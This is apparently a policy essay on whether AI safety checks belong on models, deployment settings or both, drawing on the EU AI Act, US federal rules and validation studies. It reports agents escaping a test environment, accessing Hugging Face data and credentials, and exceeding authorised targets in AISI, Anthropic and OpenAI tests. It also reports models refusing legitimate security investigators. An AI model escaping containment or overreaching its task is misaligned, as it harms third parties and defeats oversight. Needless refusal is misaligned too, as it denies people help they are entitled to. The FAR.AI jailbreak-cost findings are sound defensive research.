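The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a harder case. Kumari reports in *Decoded* that OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced unreleased model, and had switched off some of their safeguards for the test. The models exploited a previously unknown software flaw to escape the test environment, reached the internet and identified Hugging Face as a possible source of answers. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that some of the tasks were effectively impossible to complete as intended.

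In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) apply the setting view to this incident. They warn that investigators who focus on the model's behaviour, instead of the design environment and management's decisions, may help the company defend itself. The facts partly support this warning, since people at OpenAI chose to remove the safeguards and relied on a test environment that failed.

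A permit for the test might not have prevented the attack. Approving a setting assumes that the system stays within its operating envelope. The hospital's drug-order system can't move itself to the children's ward, but these agents got out of their test environment on their own. An official deciding whether to allow the test would have had to judge whether the models could defeat the barriers around them, which is a question about the models' capabilities. So for agents this capable, approving the setting depends on a good test of the model. Hugging Face had no part in the test and no chance to object.

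The attack also tests an assumption in the Knight First Amendment Institute's 2025 essay, in which Narayanan and Kapoor argued that organisations would make an AI system prove itself on less critical work before giving it access to anything consequential. Nobody gave the agents access to Hugging Face. Narayanan and Kapoor also called catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discussed, and the damage in this case was far from catastrophic. The company initially found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no tampering with its public models.

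Other details of the incident support Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Hugging Face's own security team detected and contained the attack, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect of a defence at the target. Kumari reports that when the team tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards repeatedly blocked the requests because they could not tell investigators from attackers. This is the phishing problem in reverse, because the models lacked context and refused people they should have helped.

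An incident without a deployer can also go unreported if the duty to report falls on deployers. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* argues that regulators should interpret the Act according to the purpose of its rules on models, so that similar incidents are reported.

McDermid and colleagues accept that downstream analysis has limits of this kind. Engineers use the term *particular risk* for a failure whose effects spread far beyond the part that failed, as when a bursting jet engine cuts an aircraft's power, hydraulic and fuel lines. The researchers suggest treating the theft of a model's weights as a particular risk too. A shipping regulator has neither the legal power nor the staff to deal with such risks outside shipping, so the researchers would give that job to a national AI regulator.

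That regulator would also look for failures that affect many settings, such as the loss of every transport booking system at once. Inspectors who review each setting separately can easily miss these. A hospital might plan to divert patients to a neighbour if its AI system failed, and an inspector might reasonably accept the plan. But if the neighbour relied on the same model and planned to send its patients to the first hospital, neither would have a backup, even though each approval looked sound.

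### Narayanan and Kapoor's position in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor have not withdrawn their argument. *At a glance*, their list of their most important essays, has entries up to August 2026 and still includes the 2024 essay among the foundational ones. They restated their policy view in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. It responds to the writer Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's dangers justify extraordinary restrictions on what companies can release.

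In the new essay, they concede more about cyberattacks. In 2024 they judged that open models added little risk in the automated detection of software flaws. They now write that AI might upset the balance between attackers and defenders, with schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. They accept that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run, and that evaluations before release could give defenders time to prepare if done well.

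They still oppose a system that relies on keeping dangerous models out of circulation. They argue that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions would delay the spread of dangerous models by a few months at most, and governments would need ever more intrusive controls to extend the delay. They would rather invest in *resilience*, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, through measures such as security testing for hospitals and screening of orders for synthetic biology. As a precedent, they cite the automated tools that have found software flaws at superhuman scale for years. These tools were freely available, and defenders made them part of ordinary security work.

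Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, wrote *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* in June 2026, after the US government had ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two most capable models. He argued that the order was aimed at the wrong target, because the real problem was underfunded code that those models could help fix. The Firefox team had fixed 271 bugs in a single release with the help of Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model. But by late May, only 97 (about 6%) of the 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had disclosed across 281 open-source projects had patches. Most of the flaws were not working exploits, and some of the disclosures may have been recent. Even so, the figures suggest that finding flaws has become much faster than repairing them. That is a reason to invest in repair, and also to delay wider access while the repairs catch up, which may take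 more than a few months.

Critics have also challenged the view of AI behind this case. *AI safety is sometimes a model property* disputes the 2024 essay. A forum post, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, calls it "deeply wrong" to see AI as merely a new tool that people can control without technical breakthroughs. Its author still thinks Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct, because defenders must not slow down while their adversaries speed up. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their May essay before the attack on Hugging Face, and their list of key essays includes nothing about it.

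## The case for requiring both checks

Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in May 2024 with *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, in which he argues that some safeguards belong on the model and others around it. He writes that finding the right level takes skill and that blanket statements ruling out either one are unhelpful. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor had written in AI Snake Oil only that fixing safety at the model level "alone" was unlikely to work.

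Developers sometimes address a single problem in both the model and its setting. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how, after a long-running model failed in new ways during internal use, the company worked on the model's alignment and added monitoring and user controls.

A law can also leave open whether safeguards belong in the model or in the setting where it is used. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the EU AI Act to ban, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A supplier breaks the rule if its system is meant for such images, or if the system foreseeably produces them and lacks adequate safeguards. The preamble lists safeguards of both kinds, from cleaning the training data and teaching the model to refuse,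 to filtering its output and detecting abusive users. The supplier can choose among them as long as they demonstrably work. Because a model can't detect consent, a service intended for intimate images needs a reliable way to collect proof of it.

O'Keefe's argument supports requiring a permit at each level only if whoever checks one level can't see whether the safeguards at the other are in place. This is often true. The developer doesn't know whether a pharmacist reads the hospital's orders, and the hospital can't find out whether the model would help a novice make a weapon. Supporters of layered approval also need a reason to think that people would neglect the safeguards if nobody checked, because a permit adds only paperwork for a hospital that would have kept its pharmacist anyway.

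### Four combinations of model and setting

Suppose reviewers could classify every model and every setting as acceptable or unacceptable. A model is acceptable if it has the safeguards its dangerous abilities require. A setting is acceptable if its people and equipment keep the harm from ordinary errors low.

| Model | Setting | Example | Model check alone | Setting check alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
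| Acceptable | Acceptable | Drug-order system in a hospital where a pharmacist checks every order | Allows it, rightly | Allows it, rightly |
| Acceptable | Unacceptable | The same system after the hospital removes the pharmacist | Allows it, wrongly | Refuses it, rightly |
| Unacceptable | Acceptable | A model that could coach a novice in making a pathogen, in the well-run hospital | Refuses it, perhaps too strictly | Allows it, and misses the danger elsewhere |
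| Unacceptable | Unacceptable | That model in the hospital without a pharmacist | Refuses it, for half of the reasons | Refuses it, for the other half |

The hospital without a pharmacist is the clearest argument for a setting check, because no test of the model would reveal that the pharmacist had left.

The pathogen model is a harder case. A hospital inspector has no reason to ask about pathogens and no means of testing for them, so the model could pass inspection at every hospital while someone used it through the public app to help cause an epidemic. But refusing to let hospitals use the model is an odd remedy, because their doctors are not the danger. If the developer can keep the model on its own computers and serve only vetted customers, hospitals could use it safely. Requiring a clean pass on both checks would therefore forbid some harmless uses.

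One way around this is to allow the model check to result in conditional approval, as well as a yes or no. OpenAI voluntarily did something similar with GPT-6 Astra when it limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. The regulator could approve the pathogen model for restricted release only. Whoever issues the hospital's permit would then have to confirm that the hospital was on the approved list and that outsiders couldn't reach the model through its network.

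When both the model and the setting are unacceptable, either check alone will refuse the system, but only until the problem it covers is fixed. If only the model needs approval, the developer can add the missing safeguards, reapply, and have the system approved for use in a hospital that still has no pharmacist.

### A sum for yearly harm

A simple formula shows how the two levels combine:

*yearly harm = tasks × error rate × share of errors not caught × cost per error*

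The figures here are invented. A help desk and an industrial plant use the same model, which makes one error in every 10,000 tasks. The plant can reduce its risk by switching to a model that makes a tenth as many errors, or by fitting an *interlock*, a device that physically blocks a dangerous action, so that the plant's checks catch 99% of errors.

| | Tasks a year | Errors a year | Share not caught | Cost per error | Yearly harm |
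|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help desk | 1,000,000 | 100 | 10% | $50 | $500 |
| Plant | 20,000 | 2 | 50% | $5 million | $5 million |
| Plant with the better model | 20,000 | 0.2 | 50% | $5 million | $500,000 |
| Plant with the interlock | 20,000 | 2 | 1% | $5 million | $100,000 |
| Plant with both | 20,000 | 0.2 | 1% | $5 million | $10,000 |

Because the terms multiply, each improvement cuts the harm by the same proportion whether or not the other is in place, but the second improvement saves much less money. The better model saves the original plant $4.5 million a year, but only $90,000 at a plant with an interlock. Whether a strict model standard is worth having for that saving depends on how many plants share the model. If 500 plants share it, all with interlocks, the better model saves them a total of $45 million a year, and the developer has to improve it only once.

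The help desk can lose at most $500 a year, so no site review there could save as much as it costs, even if a country could staff unlimited reviews. The formula therefore supports a second check at sensitive sites, but not at every site.

A test of the model can supply only one of the four terms, the error rate, and its accuracy depends on how closely the test tasks resemble the plant's. The plant's managers know the number of tasks, and its engineers can estimate the cost of an accident. Somebody has to test the interlock and the operators on site to learn what share of errors they catch.

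The formula also leaves out harm outside the setting and harm that doesn't come from the model's errors. If a help desk employee used the model to plan a biological attack, the model wouldn't have made an error, and the help desk's yearly harm would still come to $500. People who worry about catastrophic misuse think the most important job of a model check is to guard against it, but the formula doesn't count such misuse.

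The formula also treats each plant separately. With both improvements, each plant has an accident every 500 years on average, so 500 plants have about one a year between them. If the accidents are independent, they come one at a time and neighbouring plants can help. If all 500 plants instead share a hidden flaw that makes them fail on the same day once in 500 years, the formula still gives an average harm of $5 million a year, but the country would have no working plants that day. Each accident would also probably cost far more than $5 million, because no nearby plant could take over. McDermid and colleagues would have a national AI regulator look for this kind of shared failure.

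### Two layers in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is the most comprehensive law with two layers. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages.

The model layer applies to companies that put general-purpose AI models on the EU market, whoever their customers are. Most of them have to document the model and inform the businesses that build on it. If a model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, its developer also has to test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

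The system layer applies to *high-risk* systems, which the Act identifies by their purpose. Some are parts of products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Others have uses that the Act lists in areas such as employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Not every system in those areas counts as high-risk, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) points out. The hospital's drug-order system would probably fall under medical device law and the water company's system under critical infrastructure. The public chat app would mostly fall outside the system layer.

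The AI Act takes account of the setting through the term "intended purpose". The amended Act, as marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines this as the use the provider intends, including "the specific context and conditions of use". The provider is the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, and its instructions, sales material and technical documents establish the purpose. The Act therefore considers the setting mostly as the provider has described it.

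A supplier might try to keep the water company's system from being classed as a safety component by selling it as a tool for saving chlorine. Under the Omnibus, systems used solely for purposes such as performance optimisation are not safety components. But under its next paragraph, a system is a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, and a system that proposes settings for the chlorine valve would very likely meet that test.

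According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must follow the provider's instructions, have competent people oversee the system, monitor it, keep logs for at least six months, and report risks and incidents. A hospital that left the system unsupervised would be breaking the law even if the provider had met all of its own duties.

Some deployers must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before first use, and update the assessment when things change. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* lists these deployers as public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and businesses that use AI for credit ratings or for pricing life and health insurance. The assessment must describe how often the organisation will use the system, who it will affect, who will oversee it and what will happen if something goes wrong. Of the Act's requirements, this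 is the closest to a general review of the setting by someone who knows it.

But the duty covers only the listed high-risk uses and excludes critical infrastructure, so the water company would be exempt. The hospital would also be exempt if its system were high-risk only as a medical device. A bank that scores loan applicants has to write the assessment, while the two organisations in the example that could poison people do not. The assessment is therefore not a second safety check, perhaps because it is about rights and legislators expected other safety laws to deal with poisoning.

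### Who does the checking

Outsiders seldom check a high-risk system before its provider sells it. For every category on the list of uses except biometrics, such as face recognition, the provider assesses its own system by "internal control". This is self-certification, one of the forms of permission described earlier. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43* states that the procedure doesn't involve a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a government has designated to assess products. The provider follows the steps in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* to compare its quality management and technical documents with the Act's requirements.

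Medical devices and other regulated products follow their own sector's procedure, which may require assessment by a notified body. That body assesses the product for its stated purpose. The manufacturer can then sell it to many hospitals without the notified body visiting the ward to check that the pharmacist is there.

Testing is a partial exception. The Omnibus lets EU countries permit trials of AI in certain products, including machinery, outside the laboratory. The company must first agree a plan with an authority. Under the Act, such a plan describes the trial's geographical area, population, duration and monitoring, so an official who agrees to it has accepted something close to an operating envelope for a real place. But the agreement covers only the trial, and countries don't have to allow such trials.

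The Act doesn't cover some sensitive sites, because it excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It also excludes research and testing before a model or system reaches the market, apart from trials in real-world conditions, so it may not cover an accident inside a developer's laboratory.

### Enforcement powers and postponed duties

As of December 2026, the EU is enforcing the model layer, but most of the system layer does not yet apply. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for listed uses and from 2 August 2027 for regulated products, but the Omnibus moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The EU attributed the delay to late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities. Enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models kept its start date of 2 August 2026, as the website Tech Jack Solutions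 noted after negotiators reached the deal in May.

Older systems may never come under the new duties. If a provider has sold one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline, it can keep selling identical units afterwards without certification, unless it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. This arrangement is familiar for machines but suits AI less well, because suppliers often replace the model inside a product. The exemption's effect will depend largely on whether regulators treat a new model as a significant change.

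The Omnibus also strengthened the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The office now generally supervises systems built on those models too, when the same company or group makes both. It can demand information and access, inspect premises, make a company's promises binding and impose fines. A company that resists may face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. The office can also restrict a system or have it withdrawn from the market after notifying the national authority concerned.

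For the chat app, this means one authority oversees both the model and its use. Critical infrastructure and regulated products are exceptions, so national authorities still oversee the water company's and hospital's systems, even if a single company built both the model and the system. This makes sense because a national water or medicines regulator knows things that an office in Brussels does not. But it also means that two authorities have to share what they know in the settings where having two checks matters most.

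### High-impact uses in US federal agencies

The US government's rules for its own agencies classify AI by how it is used. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025, replaced the previous administration's several risk levels with a single category of "high-impact" AI, according to the consultancy ML Strategies (2025). AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect on rights or safety" (quoted in Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI*). The same model can be high-impact when an agency uses it to decide a benefit claim but not when the agency uses it to edit a press release.

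An agency has to test a high-impact use before deployment and monitor its effects afterwards. Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* adds that the agency must train the people who oversee the AI and offer remedies or appeals to anyone its decisions affect. If the agency can't properly reduce the risk, it must stop using the AI.

A hospital run by the Department of Veterans Affairs would therefore have to test the drug-order system for its own use, while a hospital in the EU could rely largely on the supplier's assessment. On this point the American rule is closer to a setting check. But the agency that wants the system also judges it, and the memorandum allows waivers from the minimum practices. Outside pressure comes mainly from publicity, since agencies must publish their waivers and risk findings, with reasons, and a yearly inventory of their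 AI uses.

The memorandum binds only federal agencies, so it doesn't cover a private hospital or a town's water company. It also classifies uses rather than models, and Congress hasn't passed any of the bills that would add a federal standard for models. A federal hospital could therefore comply fully with the memorandum while using the pathogen model from the table above.

### Duplicated work and blurred responsibility

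Requiring both checks may force companies to prove the same thing twice. The EU's legislators conceded in the Omnibus that compliance was more burdensome than they expected, and that the AI Act might overlap with the law on machinery. They moved machinery out of the Act's main requirements and told the Commission to write equivalent ones into machinery law. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must also specify where other product laws already give equal protection, so that the Act's duties can be reduced there. Deployers that have already written a data protection assessment can refer to it in their fundamental rights assessment.

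These overlaps were between two laws about the same product, not between a check on a model and a check on a setting, so they are evidence against layers that check the same thing. The Omnibus justifies keeping some product rules alongside the AI Act because the Act deals with risks specific to AI, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour. Layered approval needs a similar division, like McDermid and colleagues' division between upstream and downstream safety. The plant's reviewer should start from the developer's results and spend her time on the interlock instead of repeating the weapons tests.

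The complaint that two checks blur responsibility is harder to answer. In the invented example, the plant with both improvements expects $10,000 of harm a year. If its managers trust the better model and let the interlock deteriorate until the plant's checks catch only 90% of errors, expected harm returns to $100,000, which cancels the benefit of the better model. The developer is similarly tempted to leave errors for the plant to catch. A setting approval can limit this by making a set catch rate a condition, so that the plant must maintain its interlock even when the model improves.

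The general reply is that the law can make each party answer for what it controls. The Omnibus tries to do this for suppliers. If the hospital bought a general-purpose chat system and turned it into a drug-order system, it would become the provider of a high-risk system. The original supplier would have to give the hospital technical documents, warn it of known limitations and failure modes, and let it test the system. If the supplier had warned that the model misread a certain abbreviation and the hospital ignored the warning, fault would be fairly easy to assign.

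However, the supplier can avoid all this by clearly specifying that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in the standard terms might be enough, and the hospital would then be fully responsible without having any of the information.

A company that builds a high-risk system on somebody else's model gets better treatment. It and the model's supplier must agree in writing on what information, technical access and help the company needs, and a supplier that fails in this duty can be fined. Free and open-source components are exempt, but general-purpose models are not, even when they are open-weight. It isn't clear how a written agreement would work for a model that anyone can download without speaking to its developer.

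Responsibility for some accidents would still be unclear. Suppose the developer updates the model so that it makes fewer errors but sounds equally confident in all its answers. The pharmacist had been double-checking orders when the model sounded unsure, and now misses a bad one. The developer has improved its product and the hospital has followed its procedure. A regulator could settle this in advance by making the hospital responsible for the whole safety case, including the parts that depend on the developer's evidence. To make that fair, the hospital would need a right to see the evidence and to be told of every update, and a supplier's standard terms couldn't be allowed to remove that right.

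## Do a model's test results hold in a particular setting?

The hospital's right to see the developer's evidence is useful only if results from the developer's laboratory also hold on the wards. People who favour a single check on the model tend to assume they do, and people who favour site permits tend to assume the opposite. Each side may be right about different results. The highest score a model can reach and its everyday error rate are different measures, and neither helps much in predicting what the model will do when a test gives it access to the internet.

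### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. An AI model can play only through a *harness*, software that shows it the game, passes on its moves and controls what information it keeps from earlier turns.

In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, reported results for two harnesses on the same day in September 2026. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness, which is the same for every developer's model and let Astra carry forward only the notes it wrote. It scored 99.9% with the other harness, which used features OpenAI designed to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condense long histories.

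The harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning effort setting did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness, 34 points above its best result in the standard harness. OpenAI had noticed the same effect in July with its older model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the two settings retain reasoning and condense the history.

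This is good evidence that a score measures a whole system rather than the model alone. If a regulator had set a capability threshold at 80% on such a test, Astra would have been above or below it depending on software that isn't part of the model. A supplier could also build a harness for the hospital that no tester had tried.

But the choice of model made at least as much difference. The technology news site TNW, in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, gives GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the standard harness as 7.8%. Replacing Sol with Astra in that harness therefore added 55 points. Giving Astra the better harness added another 37, and could not have added more than 38 because scores stop at 100%. TNW admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% without mentioning that the harness had changed too.

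Supporters of model standards can also answer that testers should use the best harness available. The hospital's software then matters only if it is better than the tester's. The Astra results suggest how much a developer could miss by not testing this way, and five of the twelve developers in METR's comparison don't commit to it. But the hospital needs to know how its drug-order system will perform with the software it has, and it can't learn that from a best possible score. The size of the gap may also be specific to these games. ARC Prize acknowledges that they have fixed rules and goals, unlike most real work.

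### Novices in a laboratory

A model that scores well on a test may not help the person using it. Language models outperform experts on some written biology tests, which is one reason developers worry that a model could help a novice make a pathogen. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether this ability carries over to a physical laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

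Researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to work with the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The assessors didn't know who had used AI.

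Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five in the group without AI (6.6%). That difference could easily be due to chance. A panel of specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted completion rates of 27% with AI and 12% without.

The trial could easily have missed a real effect, because so few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. They therefore pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned, which suggests that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may have hindered the novices a little, or it may have more than doubled their chances. The AI group also tended to get further before failing, and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that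 the researchers tracked.

The result supports the view that a model can't be judged apart from its users. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. In the one task with enough successes to analyse, people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed. The researchers suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, which a written test with expert questions would not reveal.

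The trial gives much less support to permits for each site. It was a test of models, with an assumed user in place of a real one, and a hospital inspection would not have produced similar evidence. The written tests also seem to have erred on the side of caution, making the models look more dangerous than they were when these users had them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, because models and users' skills are improving. The newest model in the trial dates from August 2025, so the result can't show that current models would be equally unhelpful.

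### A sepsis alarm in different hospitals

For ordinary errors, some of the best evidence comes from software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records to hospitals, offers a tool that repeatedly scores each patient's risk and alerts staff when the score passes a cut-off. The tool is far simpler than a frontier model, so we can't infer from its record how well a frontier model's results would transfer. But hundreds of hospitals have used it, and outside researchers have compared its performance with the developer's claims.

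Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis prediction tool on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The usual measure for such tools is the AUROC, the probability that the tool gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than one without it. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect tool would get 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. At the cut-off they studied, the tool caught a third of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. MedCity News (2021) reported that it raised alerts on nearly a fifth of all patients, yet identified only 7% of the patients whose sepsis a clinician had missed.

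Some of this drop may have come from Epic and the researchers defining sepsis differently, rather than from the move to a new hospital. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise.

Later studies covered more hospitals and more of Epic's tools. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined 22 of these studies. The table compares the pooled AUROCs with Epic's own.

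| What the tool predicts | Epic's figure | Outside studies |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden deterioration | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

On average, the deterioration tool's result carried over almost exactly, so a developer's test can be a good guide. But individual results ranged from 0.63, in a small group of COVID patients, to 0.85. For sepsis, one study of nine hospitals found values from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72. A hospital that knew only the average could not have told how well a tool would work for its own patients.

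Epic released a second version of the sepsis tool in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it across 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
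| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

This time, the developer's figures of 0.83 to 0.86 held up well, and two of the four sites did better. The sites differ most in their cut-offs. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off of 37, its staff would have received fewer alerts, but the tool would have missed more than 40% of cases. Michigan could have learned from a test elsewhere that the tool worked, but not which cut-off to use.

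All four health systems had also trained the tool further on their own past patients before using it, so the researchers can't say how it would have performed without that training. Further training produces a different model under Sun and colleagues' proposed definition, so by that definition the study followed four models. Its good results support adapting a model to each site at least as much as they support trusting a single test.

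Supporters of model standards can point out that the second version beat the first at all four sites and at every cut-off, so a buyer who had compared them at any one site would have made the right choice for the other three. The local training may have given the second version an advantage, however. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a 2026 review of sepsis treatment, reports that another tool, Sepsis Watch, has performed strongly across several health systems, but adds that such results are uncommon.

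Test results also depend on the scoring method. At Emory, the second version's AUROC was 0.90 when the researchers counted each patient once, but 0.76 when they counted every prediction made during the hospital stay. That gap is wider than the one between the best and worst of the four health systems. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside studies of the first version found AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83, and differences in method may partly explain that range. Researchers have to check that both testers counted the same way before concluding that a result failed to transfer.

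### Agents that could reach the internet

An AI agent's behaviour may also be harmless in one setting and damaging in another. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to tamper with a public software project, but a human reviewer stopped it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

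During Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, its models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, according to the company's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026). Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner had left a connection open. The company found six such runs among the 141,006 it reviewed. If the network had been closed, the same models could have tried the same things without affecting anybody.

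Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour. As the developer, Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but it is hard to dispute that the open connection turned an exercise into a break-in. AISI likewise stresses that its conditions don't reflect how the public uses these models. Neither organisation's figures can therefore predict how often an agent would misbehave in an office or a water plant.

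The models still differed under the same conditions. AISI's counts imply that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44. These proportions are not very reliable, because some agents found and used material that earlier agents had left online, and faulty instructions made the task look impossible in some runs. But faulty instructions don't fully explain the behaviour, since AISI also saw it in some runs where the agent had what it needed to solve the task properly.

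Anthropic's three models also reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. The oldest carried on, Mythos 5 reasoned itself back into believing it was in a simulation, and the newest stopped. The models were working on different exercises, so Anthropic is cautious about inferring a trend.

OpenAI ran a more controlled comparison. After the attack on Hugging Face, it built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. If that is right, changing the model removed the problem without changing the setting. But OpenAI designed, ran and reported the test itself, and a score of zero on a test inspired by one incident is weak evidence about how Astra would behave in a different kind of task.

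Two of these models misbehaved in tests run by separate organisations. GPT-5.6 Sol was involved in both the Hugging Face attack and the AISI incident, and Mythos 5 in both the AISI incident and one of Anthropic's. This is some evidence that the tendency comes from the models themselves and persists across test settings, and it suggests that a warning from one tester would have been worth heeding at the next. But all the tests concerned hacking and ran with safeguards removed, so they are too alike to show whether the tendency would appear in a system that drafts drug orders.

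### Safeguards under identical conditions

Differences between developers are clearest when one tester attacks all of their models in the same way. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, did this with four models in July 2026. According to FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the group automatically combined known jailbreak techniques and sent the models several hundred thousand prompts seeking help with chemical, biological, cyber and other attacks. It then estimated how much an attacker would need to spend to find a *universal jailbreak*, one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a given field.

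FAR.AI found a universal jailbreak, an attack that worked in every field tested, for xAI's Grok 4.5 at a cost of $58 and for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at a cost of less than $300. It found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or for GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one with its methods would cost more than $14,000.

The attacks and the tester were the same for every model, so the hundredfold gap must come from what the developers did. The gap affects everyone, because an attacker can choose whichever model is easiest to break. The relevant setting for this kind of risk is the open internet, and a test against anonymous attackers is already close to real conditions.

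The figures depend on FAR.AI's own toolkit, and FAR.AI held some attacks back. It describes its ranking as a floor, not a certificate of safety, and says a skilled attacker could find many more ways in. It also tested the models together with the filters and monitoring around them. The results therefore support checking developers, but they may not hold for a customer who gets the same model through another service with different filters.

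A good result on one kind of safety test also does not guarantee a good result on another. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that resisted FAR.AI's attacks, but it exceeded its authorised target in almost half of OpenAI's trials. The two tests differed in whether the safeguards were on and whether the danger came from a malicious user or the agent itself. A model standard that relied on either test alone would have given a misleading picture of Sol.

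### A comparison that would settle the dispute

Most of these studies change the model or the setting, but not both. FAR.AI compared four models under one set of conditions, and the sepsis study followed one tool across nine hospitals. To find out whether the model or the setting matters more, researchers would need to test several models, each in the same several settings.

Suppose they tried two models for drafting drug orders, X and Y, in two hospitals, A and B. The table shows three patterns they might find, with invented error counts per 1,000 orders.

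| | X at A | X at B | Y at A | Y at B | Check that would find the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model matters | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | One test of each model |
| The hospital matters | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | One inspection of each hospital |
| The pairing matters | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | A test of each model in each hospital |

The first pattern would support approving the model once. The second would support approving each site, but an inspector could examine the hospital's records and procedures largely without considering which model it used. The third would be a problem for almost everyone, because both models and both hospitals average 2.5 errors, and a regulator who checked the models and the hospitals separately would see no difference between them. Layered approval would help only if the second check tested the specific model in the specific hospital.

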